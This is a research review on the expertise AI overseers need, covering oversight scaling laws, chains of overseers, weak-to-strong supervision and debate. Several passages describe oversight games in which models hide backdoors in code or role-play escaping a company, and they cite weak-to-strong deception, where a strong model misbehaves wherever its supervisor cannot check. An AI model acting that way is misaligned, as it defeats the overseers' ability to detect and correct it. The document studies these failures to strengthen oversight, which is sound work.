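Cohen and Levinthal treated absorptive capacity as a property of a single firm. Lane and Lubatkin (1998) argued that it depends on the pair of firms, since a company may learn easily from one partner and hardly at all from another. They called this relative absorptive capacity and studied it in alliances between pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies. A pharmaceutical company learned more from its partner when the two companies' employees published in more of the same outlets, a sign that they shared a field. The effect may be small, though. In *The temporal effects of relative and firm-level absorptive capacity on interorganizational learning*, Schildt, Keil and Maula (2012) used patent citations to follow learning in alliances over time and found that technological similarity increased learning only modestly.

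If the idea carries over, whether a regulator has enough expertise depends on what it is evaluating. The same staff might be able to judge one developer's safety report but not follow another's, because the second developer uses methods they have never worked with.

A firm looking for a partner has a reason to avoid too much similarity, because a partner that knows exactly the same things has nothing to teach. Nooteboom, Vanhaverbeke and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal Cognitive Distance and Absorptive Capacity*, put the two considerations into one model. Cognitive distance, $D$, is the difference in how two firms understand the world as a result of their different histories. Absorptive capacity $A$ falls with distance, the novelty value $N$ of what the partner knows rises with it, and the firm's innovative performance $L$ is the product:

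$$A = a_1 - a_2D,\qquad N = b_1 + b_2D,\qquad L = A\times N$$

All four constants are positive. If novelty rises quickly enough, performance rises with distance up to $D^*=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{a_1}{a_2}-\tfrac{b_1}{b_2}\right)$ and then falls.

Nooteboom and colleagues studied 116 large chemical, car and pharmaceutical companies, which formed 994 technology alliances between 1986 and 1996. They measured distance on a scale from 0 to 100, by comparing the fields in which a firm and its partners held patents, and measured performance by counting the firm's new patents. For exploratory patents, those in fields where the firm had held none for five years, they found the predicted inverted U. Performance peaked at a distance of 38.1, where it was 162% higher than at zero. The most distant firm in the sample was at 52.5, so the data cover only the beginning of the decline. The published version,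 *Optimal Cognitive Distance and Absorptive Capacity* (2007), reports the same shape. Schulze and Brojerdi also found an inverted U for technological distance in 53 collaborative development projects, although they describe the earlier evidence as mixed.

The curve rises only because firms gain from novelty, which overseers aren't looking for, so it doesn't support keeping a moderate distance between overseers and the systems they judge. Without $N$, the model leaves only the falling line for $A$. Oversight is probably closer to the results for patents in familiar fields, where firms mainly need to coordinate quickly and without errors. In the basic model for those patents, performance fell as distance grew, with no peak, though a more elaborate version showed a much weaker form of the same curve. An overseer might still want some distance because staff with exactly the developer's background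 could share its blind spots, but patent counts can't be used to test that.

The study also found that a firm's own stock of patents helped it less as its partners became more distant. Of the three explanations that Nooteboom and colleagues compared, the one that best fit the data was that firms that already know a lot have to look further afield to find anything new. This explanation concerns the value of what a partner knows, and we can infer little from it about whether the firm can understand that knowledge. The result is therefore probably not an example of the effect Leahy and Neary predicted, in which a firm's own knowledge eventually stops helping it.

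### Oversight as a contest between two players

Alliance partners usually want to understand each other, but an AI system under oversight may be trying to evade it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models this situation as a game between the overseer, called the Guard, and a usually more capable player, called Houdini, who tries to defeat oversight.

They scored the players with Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which the difference between two players' scores gives the chance that one beats the other. If the overseer's score is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

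$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer with the same score as its opponent wins half the time. If it is 200 points behind, it wins 24% of the time, and at 400 points behind, 9%. By the same formula, it needs a lead of about 380 points to win 90% of the time and about 800 to win 99%. Each further tenfold cut in its failure rate takes roughly another 400 points. So an overseer has to be much better at the task than its opponent before people can rely on it.

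These scores describe skill at one particular game. Engels and colleagues wanted to know how that skill depends on general ability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. They proposed a curve with three phases:

$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & \text{if } g\le g_1\\[2pt] E_1+\alpha\,(g-g_1) & \text{if } g_1<g<g_2\\[2pt] E_2 & \text{if } g\ge g_2\end{cases}$$

Below a general ability of $g_1$, the player can't really play, and a little more ability doesn't help. For example, a slightly brighter toddler still loses every chess game. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points of skill at the game. Above $g_2$, the player has mastered the game, and more ability adds no skill.

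A counting game shows all three phases. Two players take turns counting upward by one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 or 16 can force a win, so more intelligence doesn't help a player who has already worked that out. When Engels and colleagues had language models write programs to play this game, the scores were flat, then rose, then flattened again, with some irregularities among the weaker models.

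They then turned to four games that resemble oversight more closely:

- In Mafia, a party game, five villagers discuss and vote to find the one hidden enemy among them. The villagers are the overseers.
- In Debate, a judge who can't see the source material picks between the two debaters' answers.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a harmful change in a program, and another reviews the code.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays its monitor. A third model narrates events and decides who won.

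For each game, they fitted one line to the overseers' scores and another to their opponents'. The last column gives the overseer's predicted chance of success against a system 400 points above it in general ability, assuming the overseer can work through a chain of intermediate models and uses the best number of steps.

| Game | Does the overseer improve with general ability? | Does the opponent? | Predicted success at a gap of 400 |
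| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Yes | Hardly | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Yes, faster than the opponent | Yes | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Only slightly | Yes, steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Yes | Hardly | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is much higher than the others, but so is the score expected by chance. A judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while a player who acts at random in the other three games almost never wins. Oversight therefore seems to mostly fail at this gap in all four games.

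### How fast the overseer has to improve

The slopes matter more than the success rates for deciding how much expertise an overseer needs, because they describe what happens as systems get better. Suppose both players are on the sloping part of their curves, with slopes $m_G$ for the overseer and $m_H$ for the opponent. If the opponent gains $\Delta g_H$ points of general ability, the overseer keeps the same odds only if it gains

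$$\Delta g_G=\frac{m_H}{m_G}\,\Delta g_H$$

The need for expertise grows at a different rate for each kind of task. In a game where the ratio is one half, the overseer has to improve by 50 points when the system improves by 100. If the ratio is 2, the overseer has to improve by 200. In Debate and Wargames the ratio is close to zero, so a more capable system is hardly any harder to oversee, and the overseer largely keeps the benefit of its own improvement. The ratio is below 1 in Mafia and well above 1 in Backdoor Code.

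The slopes alone don't determine how well an overseer does. In Wargames the opponent barely improves with ability, yet the overseer does worse than in any other game, which suggests that it starts far behind. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for forms of oversight that favor the overseer from the start and reward its ability more than its opponent's. An organization that can choose how to check a system should probably give that choice as much attention as hiring, since a more favorable kind of check could be worth hundreds of points.

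The slope in Backdoor Code is steep because more capable models more often produced a hidden change that worked at all. When the change did work, the reviewer was no less likely to find it than one from a weaker model. Even the strongest opponents barely reached a 50% success rate against the weakest reviewers. The models Engels and colleagues tested may not yet have been able to write working code reliably. Once models can, further gains in capability will no longer raise their success rate in this way, and the data don't show whether they would then get better at hiding their changes.

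The experiments, run mostly between February and April 2025, used 14 models with general ratings from 1103 to 1377. No two models were more than 274 points apart, so the success rates at a gap of 400 come from extending the fitted lines beyond the observed range and assuming they never flatten. The opponents were deceptive because they were instructed to be, and a model trained to deceive, or one with its own reasons to, might behave quite differently. The hidden changes in the code were often obvious to humans, and the escapes were role-played in a story. Debate results varied with the questions, and on one of the four question sets, neither judges nor debaters improved much with ability. The strongest models of late 2026 are also far more capable than any of those tested. The rates of 9% or 13% are therefore best treated as illustrations. The finding that the slopes differ so much between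 tasks is more reliable, since it comes from the range the experiments covered.

### Chains of overseers

If a gap of 400 points is too wide to oversee directly, the overseer might cross it in stages. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next, and so on up to the system the overseer needs to evaluate. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

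Engels and colleagues worked out when this helps. The simplest case has both slopes equal to 1. Let $\Delta_g$ be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, and $\Delta_d$ the gap in skill at the task itself, meaning the system's score as an opponent minus the first overseer's score as an overseer. With $n$ equal steps, the chance of success is

$$p(n)=\left(1+10^{\left(\Delta_d-\Delta_g+\Delta_g/n\right)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

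The table shows two invented games. In the favorable one, the system is 800 points ahead in general ability but only 200 points ahead at the task. In the unfavorable one, it is 400 points ahead in general ability but 600 points ahead at the task.

| Steps | Favorable game: chance per step | Favorable game: whole chain | Unfavorable game: chance per step | Unfavorable game: whole chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
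| 1 | 24% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 91% | 68% | 15% | 0.05% |
| 8 | 95% | 65% | 19% | Under 0.001% |

The difference comes from $\Delta_d-\Delta_g$, which is the opponent's lead when the two players have the same general ability. In the favorable game it is −600, so an overseer facing an equally capable system is 600 points ahead. Only the capability gap at each step reduces this lead. With a single step of 800 points, the overseer is 200 points behind. With four steps of 200 points, it is 400 points ahead at each step. Eight steps do slightly worse than four because shortening the steps further makes each one only a little more reliable while adding more steps that can fail.

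In the unfavorable game, $\Delta_d-\Delta_g$ is +200, so even an overseer as capable as the system it faces is 200 points behind and wins only 24% of the time. Shortening the steps cannot raise the win rate above that, so each added link multiplies the chance of success by less than a quarter. The overseer's best option is a single attempt, which will probably fail.

A single step is also best when equally capable players have even odds, because the overseer's chance of winning each step is then at most 50%. Engels and colleagues showed that when the game strongly favors the overseer, the best number of steps approaches $\Delta_g\ln(10)/400$, or about one step for every 174 points of $\Delta_g$.

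According to the formula, a larger general gap makes oversight easier if $\Delta_d$ stays the same. This result is counterintuitive, and it doesn't mean that an overseer should prefer a smarter opponent. If a system needs 800 extra points of general ability to gain a 200-point lead at the task, then systems closer to the overseer's own level must be quite bad at the task, and the chain starts with those systems.

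A good chain can make up for much of an overseer's shortage of in-house skill. Suppose the overseer in the favorable game loses 200 points of ability, perhaps because its best people leave, so both gaps grow by 200. Its chance of success falls from 24% to 9% if it oversees the system directly, but only from 68% to 62% if it uses a chain and adds a step or two. A chain can't replace in-house skill altogether, because the overseer has to win the first round itself. In the unfavorable game, a chain makes a weak overseer's position worse.

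Before relying on a chain, an overseer would want to know whether the game favors the overseer. If the slopes are equal, it can find out by testing overseers against opponents of the same general ability, without access to a superhuman system. If the slopes are unequal, the advantage changes as general ability increases. In Backdoor Code, the overseer is ahead at low levels of ability and behind at high ones, and the best strategy goes from multiple steps back to one as the gap widens. A chain that worked well for several generations of models could therefore stop working for the next.

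All of this is theoretical, because the experiments tested only single rounds. The formula treats the rounds as independent, but in practice a model that evaded its overseer at the second step would oversee the third, and might help the next model evade oversight. Related models could also make the same errors, because developers train them on similar data.

### Distance between tasks

Evaluating work can require knowledge of its field as well as general ability, so a very able person may be unable to evaluate a specialist in another field. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) presents an economic model of this problem. The model describes a lead scientist or engineer whose team works on related tasks, and does not address AI.

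The tasks lie along a line, with the leader's own expertise at one end. Each task has a hidden answer, A or B, and neighboring tasks tend to have the same answer. A team member who works learns the answer to their own task, and a member who shirks can only make something up. Since the leader can't see these answers, the only way to check a report is to compare it with the answer to some other task. At a distance $d$, the two answers agree with probability

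$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\lambda d}$$

where $\lambda$ measures how quickly tasks become unrelated. At zero distance the comparison is perfect. At a great distance it is no better than a coin toss, however well the checker knows their own subject.

The leader motivates people by paying a bonus when their reports match. As matches become less informative, the bonus has to grow, and the expected payment that makes someone at distance $d$ work is $c\,(1+e^{\lambda d})$, where $c$ is the cost of their effort. Because this payment rises faster and faster with distance, one long link can cost more than several short ones. With $\lambda=2$, one person at the far end of the line ($d=1$) and another halfway along, the leader pays about $12.1c$ to check both directly. If the leader checks only the nearer person, who then serves as the check on the farther one, the total falls to about $7.4c$.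 Ichihashi and colleagues prove that such a chain, ordered by distance from the leader's expertise, is always the cheapest arrangement that leaves nobody with a reason to shirk.

This sounds like nested oversight, and both models favor several short links over one long one, at least when the game is favorable. But in the economic model, everyone who works finds the right answer, and money can always buy that work. It has no equivalent of the unfavorable game, in which a link fails no matter how short it is. The economic model therefore fits a regulator coordinating human specialists fairly well, but it fits a chain of AI models that might deceive one another much less well.

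Its prediction about what overseers choose to look at may be more useful. Spreading people out along the line produces more knowledge, but keeping them close to the leader makes them easier to check. In one example with four people, the farthest would ideally sit 0.89 of the way along the line if monitoring were not a problem. When it is, that person moves back to 0.63, and the leader accepts knowing less about everything beyond. An overseer's lack of expertise can therefore be hard to see from the results. A regulator strong in cybersecurity and weak in biology might commission many good cybersecurity evaluations and few in biology, and each evaluation it receives would look competent.

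People near the leader in the chain also check those farther away, never the reverse, even though a report from farther out would be useful. Ichihashi and colleagues show that if two people's pay depends on agreement with each other, both may shirk, since neither gains from working when the other doesn't. An overseer that relies on two unverified AI models to check each other could have a similar problem. Someone the overseer already has reason to trust eventually has to check one of them.

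### Training a strong model on weak supervision

Earlier, more hopeful research examined whether the overseer's capability needs to keep pace with the model's at all. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, from OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on the answers of much weaker ones. A model trained this way could copy its supervisor, including its mistakes. But a strong model may already know how to do the task from its earlier training, in which case the supervisor only has to convey which task to do.

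The researchers trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They trained a large model on those labels, and, for comparison, trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{strong model with weak labels}-\text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels}-\text{weak model}}$$

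If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on correct answers scores 80%, and the strong model trained on weak labels scores 70%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model trained on weak labels did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it did as well as the one trained on correct answers.

On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 model supervised by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers added a training term that, in the words of *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), "reinforces the strong model's confidence in its own predictions." The results were much poorer for reward modeling, the task of predicting which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer. That is unfortunate for oversight, because an overseer's job is mostly to judge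 which answer is better.

Burns and colleagues named two ways their experiment was easier than the real problem. Their strong models had learned from text written by humans, who could already do these tasks well, so the right behavior was probably easy to bring out. Future models may also be very good at predicting what humans would say, which would make them more likely to copy their supervisors' mistakes. In practice, calculating the PGR also requires correct answers, and an overseer who had those would not need to rely on weak supervision.

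Research since then has mostly made the result more conditional:

- **The size of the gap matters.** In an image-recognition benchmark, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the share recovered was high when the supervisor was nearly as good as the strong model could be, and fell steadily as the supervisor got weaker.
- **So does the quality of the supervisor.** The theoretical analysis in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. It concludes that the weak model has to be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise lists an informative supervisor among the conditions for success, and finds that improvement then stalls at a level set by the noise in the supervisor's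 labels.
- **More supervision can hurt.** *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points to large experiments in which adding more and more of the weak model's labels eventually destroyed the effect.
- **The strong model's preparation counts as well.** Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, studied reasoning models that learned from scarce, noisy or substitute rewards. Models that quickly earned the maximum reward had mostly memorized. Training on written-out reasoning beforehand was necessary for them to learn something more general.

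*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that training on a weak supervisor's labels still falls short of training on correct answers, and tries to narrow the gap by learning which of those labels to trust. This shifts the difficulty to telling the supervisor's good judgments from its bad ones, and an overseer who could always do that would already be in a much stronger position.

More worryingly for an overseer of advanced AI, average accuracy may hide where the errors are. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) summarizes work by Yang and colleagues on what they call weak-to-strong deception, in which a strong model behaves as its supervisor expects wherever the supervisor can evaluate it, and misbehaves elsewhere. A high PGR on the tasks the overseer can grade would be little evidence of how the model behaves on the others. Weak supervision may therefore reduce the expertise an overseer needs to get useful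 work out of a system much more than it reduces the expertise needed to establish that the system is safe.

### When ability is not the problem

An overseer sometimes fails for reasons that have little to do with its capability. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine AI models as safety monitors. All of them fell far short of what was achievable, and their performance had no detectable relation to their capability, but they did almost perfectly once they were told what to compare. With only nine models, the test could have missed all but a large effect of capability. Still, a person who knew what the monitor should check would apparently have helped far more than a stronger monitor.

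Nor would greater expertise by itself stop a system from behaving differently whenever it suspected a test.

None of these studies measured how well a regulator or a company oversees AI systems of increasing ability. Engels and colleagues could place a model on their curves because it played the same game hundreds of times and had a public rating for general ability. A team of inspectors has no such rating. It may be far better than a given AI system at noticing that a manager is evasive and far worse at reading a million lines of code, so a single number for the capability gap might not mean much. Institutions can also do things the models could not, such as taking more time, demanding documents, or refusing approval until the developer submits something easier to check. These powers could make their curves more favorable than the models'. But institutions might equally be on the flat part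 at the left of the curve, where hiring a few more people makes no difference because the whole team still lacks the ability to begin judging the work.

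## How far AI assistance can stand in for the overseer's own expertise

An overseer that can't judge a system's work on its own could have another AI model explain the work, search it for mistakes or argue against it. But the overseer often can't judge the second model's work either. Scalable oversight methods are designed for this problem, and debate is the one with the most developed theory.

### Why a weak judge can decide hard questions

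*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting.

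In the board game Go, for example, a novice can't tell whether a move by a superhuman program is good. But if a second copy of the program plays against the first until the game ends, the novice can count the score. Whether the move is good depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations. One game between strong players is evidence about the whole tree, because either player would have taken a better branch if it had found one.

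Counting prime numbers gives a more exact example. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are among the first 1,048,576 whole numbers. The judge can add, and can test whether a single number is prime, but has no time to test a million. So Alice also has to give the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong, and her opponent Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. The judge needs to know very little, even though Alice and Bob need to know a great deal to play well.

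In general, let $H$ be the judge's yes-or-no verdict on a question $q$ after hearing statements $x_0, x_1, x_2$ and so on. Alice can win if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

Alice can win if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on until the judge accepts. Without help, an efficient judge can answer only the questions that efficient algorithms can solve. If someone proposes a solution, the judge can also handle problems like factoring, where solutions are easy to check. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question and both sides play perfectly, the judge can handle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and do not expect practical systems to reach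 all of PSPACE.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, recognized 59.4% of the digits from six randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters then saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, six in total, with one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time when the dishonest debater had to choose its false answer in advance, and 74.4% when it could change its answer.

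In this experiment the debaters had more information than the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested this as a substitute for greater ability, because few systems at the time were more capable than people. Many later experiments have used the same substitute, which makes their results harder to apply to an overseer that lacks expertise.

### What the theory saves the judge

The original proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A real debater might be honest and still lose, because refuting a lie could take more computation than it can perform. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater always has a feasible strategy. In one of them, a model writes out its whole argument, its opponent points to a step it disputes, and people judge only that step. The number of human judgments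 stays the same however long the argument is.

Another version allows for disagreement among people. Suppose a model is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because it predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If its opponent objects, human raters look at that study. The first model wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

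*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate the judge has to read if the debaters are all-powerful. For a computation with 1,048,576 elementary steps, the judge reads at most 23 bits. One debater lists the result of every step, and the other gives the position of an alleged error, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads the position, the disputed result and the two inputs to that step.

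These results save the judge time, but the judge still has to be competent. A regulator could use such a protocol to replace a thousand hours of competent reading with one hour of it. The 2023 theorems cover only arguments that people could have checked in full, given enough time. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and they don't establish what happens if those judgments are wrong on some questions.

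A dishonest debater can also split an easy question into parts so hard that its opponent can't find the flaw, even though both know there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes this obfuscated arguments problem, which had already occurred in earlier experiments, and proposes a remedy. The opponent only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, and the first debater has to identify an estimate that is wrong. If neither can locate the flaw, the opponent can give low estimates and win. However, a correct argument can also lose if small changes in the estimates would overturn its conclusion. The July 2026 revision fixes an error in an earlier version's main theorem, caused by how the researchers had defined this kind of sensitivity.

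Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether debate's assumptions are realistic. Debate needs two models with equal abilities and the right incentives, and one of them has to be truthful. Their alternative uses a single model and works, among other cases, when a conclusion would survive changes to a small fraction of the human judgments behind it. If that fraction is 1%, a false conclusion would require more than 1% of the judgments to be wrong, and a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those about 95% of the time. The full protocol is more complicated, because the model could also lie about which judgments the argument needs. If a single wrong judgment could overturn the conclusion, spot checks don't help. So an overseer has a reason to ask for safety arguments that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence, even if a more fragile argument would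 be shorter.

### Experiments with human judges

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested a much simpler method than debate. Participants answered hard multiple-choice questions and could chat with a model that often made mistakes. One set of questions, MMLU, contained exam questions, many on specialized subjects. The other, QuALITY, asked about stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit so that nobody could read the whole story.

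| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, but the experiment was small and in some ways easier than real oversight. The results for each test come from four people, because Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth who had done far better than the others without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn what worked, and real overseers rarely get this feedback. The MMLU group was also overconfident. When its combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

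The two improvements may have had different causes. On QuALITY, participants could easily check the model's quotations by searching the story for them, but on MMLU they had nothing to check against. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that participants were less likely to answer an MMLU question correctly if they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. They suspect that participants succeeded partly by giving their own answer when they knew it and trusting the model when they didn't. That strategy works only as long as people know things that the model doesn't, and it involves very little evaluation.

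*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with human debaters because the models of the time argued poorly. The 19 participants at New York University included 12 members of the university's debate team. In each debate, two people who had read a science fiction story argued for opposite answers to a question about it, before a judge who had not read it. The debaters could show the judge short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. The study compared debate with "consultancy," in which the judge talked to a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

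Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the debates the judge got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater might have found. In consultancy, 52% of the errors occurred because the expert had obscured the evidence, and a more skilled expert would probably obscure it better. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges did equally well in debate and consultancy.

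Khan and colleagues tested models of different strengths in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). According to Recchia and colleagues, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. This fits what Michael and colleagues had expected. An overseer that relies on a single persuasive adviser may therefore make less accurate judgments when that adviser is stronger.

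The judges in Michael's experiment lacked the story but would have understood it easily. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested weak models as judges. But when the judge saw the same material as the debaters and was simply less able, debate could do worse than letting the judge answer alone, according to a later summary in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2026). The evidence for debate is therefore strongest for overseers that could understand the material if they had the time or access. This includes a regulator with competent engineers and a million pages of logs, but not one without engineers.

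Engels and colleagues found that models with greater general ability were better judges of debates but hardly better debaters. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions never got harder, so the more capable judges may simply have known more of the answers.

### When the assistant is usually right

An AI adviser that is wrong half the time is unrealistic. Most people know that a modern model is usually right, which gives them good reason to defer to it. Recchia and colleagues ran two studies under these conditions, with questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and the model's initial answers were right 75% of the time.

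In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each before and after talking to the model. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's initial answer. Before the conversation, half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers, somewhat like a one-round debate. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis they did better than the other participants on the questions the model had got wrong.

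The second study gave 106 people far more time. Each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question after reading the model's answer. Half also received a model-written list of points to investigate. The group with the list scored 73%, and the group without it scored 74%.

The research tended to make people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence for what one already believes. People who found support for part of the model's explanation may have taken it as support for the conclusion. The pattern also appeared among participants who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

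Another ten people did the same research without seeing the model's answers and averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people with AI help, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the model's answers held anyone back, but they show that some people without AI help could find errors that most people with help missed. An overseer would want to know who on its staff can do this.

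The better a model gets, the harder it is to improve on deference. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability $g$. Using the rates defined earlier, an overseer who sometimes overrules the model will be right more often than one who always accepts its answer only if

$$(1-g)\,\text{TNR} > g\,(1-\text{TPR})$$

An overseer improves on the model's accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. If the model is right 75% of the time and the overseer catches half the wrong answers, the overseer must reject fewer than one in six of the right ones. If the model is right 95% of the time and the overseer still catches half the wrong ones, that limit falls to about one in 38. Staff who know or sense this may stop objecting to the model's answers.

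But someone who always defers catches no errors. Where a single accepted error could be disastrous, an overseer should be willing to lose some accuracy to catch more errors. Asking for arguments on both sides looks more useful for that purpose than the overall scores suggest.

### When models agree

Jiang and colleagues replaced the contest with cooperation. In their method, called disagreement resolution, two models look for the exact point on which they differ, examine the evidence, and may change their answers. After at most five rounds, a weaker model reads the discussion and decides. They tested the method on 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models had disagreed and exactly one was right. The scores are averages over two pairs of strong models, two judges and three sets of questions.

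| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The judge answers alone | 19.6% |
| The judge reads a debate | 49.2% |
| The judge reads the two models' separate arguments | 57.0% |
| The judge reads a disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The more accurate model answers alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution clearly beat debate, but debate was a weak baseline. On each question, one of the two models was right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. An overseer who knew which model was generally better and always accepted its answer would have done slightly better than one using disagreement resolution.

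The weak judge also contributed almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues checked this for one judge, which accepted the answer in 605 of the 607 cases where the two models agreed. So most of the errors, on more than a third of the questions, came from both models settling on the same wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap." On the hardest questions, most discussions between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 ended this way. Judges scored about 38% after reading these discussions, compared with about 57% after reading the two models' separate arguments. The method also assumes that both models are trying to be truthful.

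These models had talked to each other, but models trained on similar data can make the same mistake without any contact. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) raises this concern. If an assistant tends to miss the errors that the overseen model makes, its approval is weak evidence that the model's work is correct.

Adding more assistants helps only up to a point. Suppose a fraction $s$ of a system's errors are blind spots that every available assistant shares, and each assistant independently misses a fraction $m$ of the rest. The share of errors that $k$ assistants all miss is

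$$s+(1-s)\,m^k$$

With $s=5\%$ and $m=10\%$, one assistant misses 14.5% of the errors, two miss 6.0% and three miss 5.1%. Adding more assistants can't bring the rate below 5%. If the overseer assumed that the assistants' errors were independent, it would expect three of them to miss only about 0.3%, which is about 17 times too low. It can't discover this by comparing the assistants with each other, because they all agree on the shared blind spots. It needs an outside source, such as an expert, a physical test or a trusted reference answer.

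Correlated errors are a particular problem for debate. Irving and colleagues want evenly matched debaters and suggest using two copies of the same model, but two copies have the same gaps in their knowledge, so neither can expose a mistake that both miss. Models from different developers might share fewer gaps, but one may be the stronger debater, and the judge could believe it because it argues better, even when it is wrong.

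### What the judge still has to supply

In theory, a judge can sometimes follow an argument without understanding its subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow their dispute to a single inference, and the judge may be able to check its logic without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues admit that this example will probably leave readers uneasy. Their theory implies that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve, but nobody knows whether people are above that threshold.

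Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that a judge needs some ability to learn anything from two opposing arguments, and that the weakest judges they tested apparently had too little. With one pair of strong models, the weakest judge did 6.3 percentage points better with disagreement resolution than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 points better with debate. Research on people working with AI shows a similar pattern. Recchia and colleagues cite a review in which Vaccaro's team examined 106 experiments. People and AI together typically did better than either alone when the people were better at the task to begin with, but typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Those who already know more seem to get more out of outside help, much as Cohen and Levinthal argued about firms.

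The overseer also has to choose the assistant, and it can't rely on how sure the assistant sounds. The models in Jiang's experiment rated their confidence as high, medium or low, which the researchers counted as 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The error score is the average squared difference between this number and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every rating were high, the score would be about 0.06 for right answers and 0.56 for wrong ones. The actual scores were 0.07 to 0.14 for right answers and 0.41 to 0.55 for wrong ones, so most ratings were probably high in both cases. An overseer would learn more from the assistant's record on questions in the same field with trusted answers, but someone has to know the field well enough to supply those answers.

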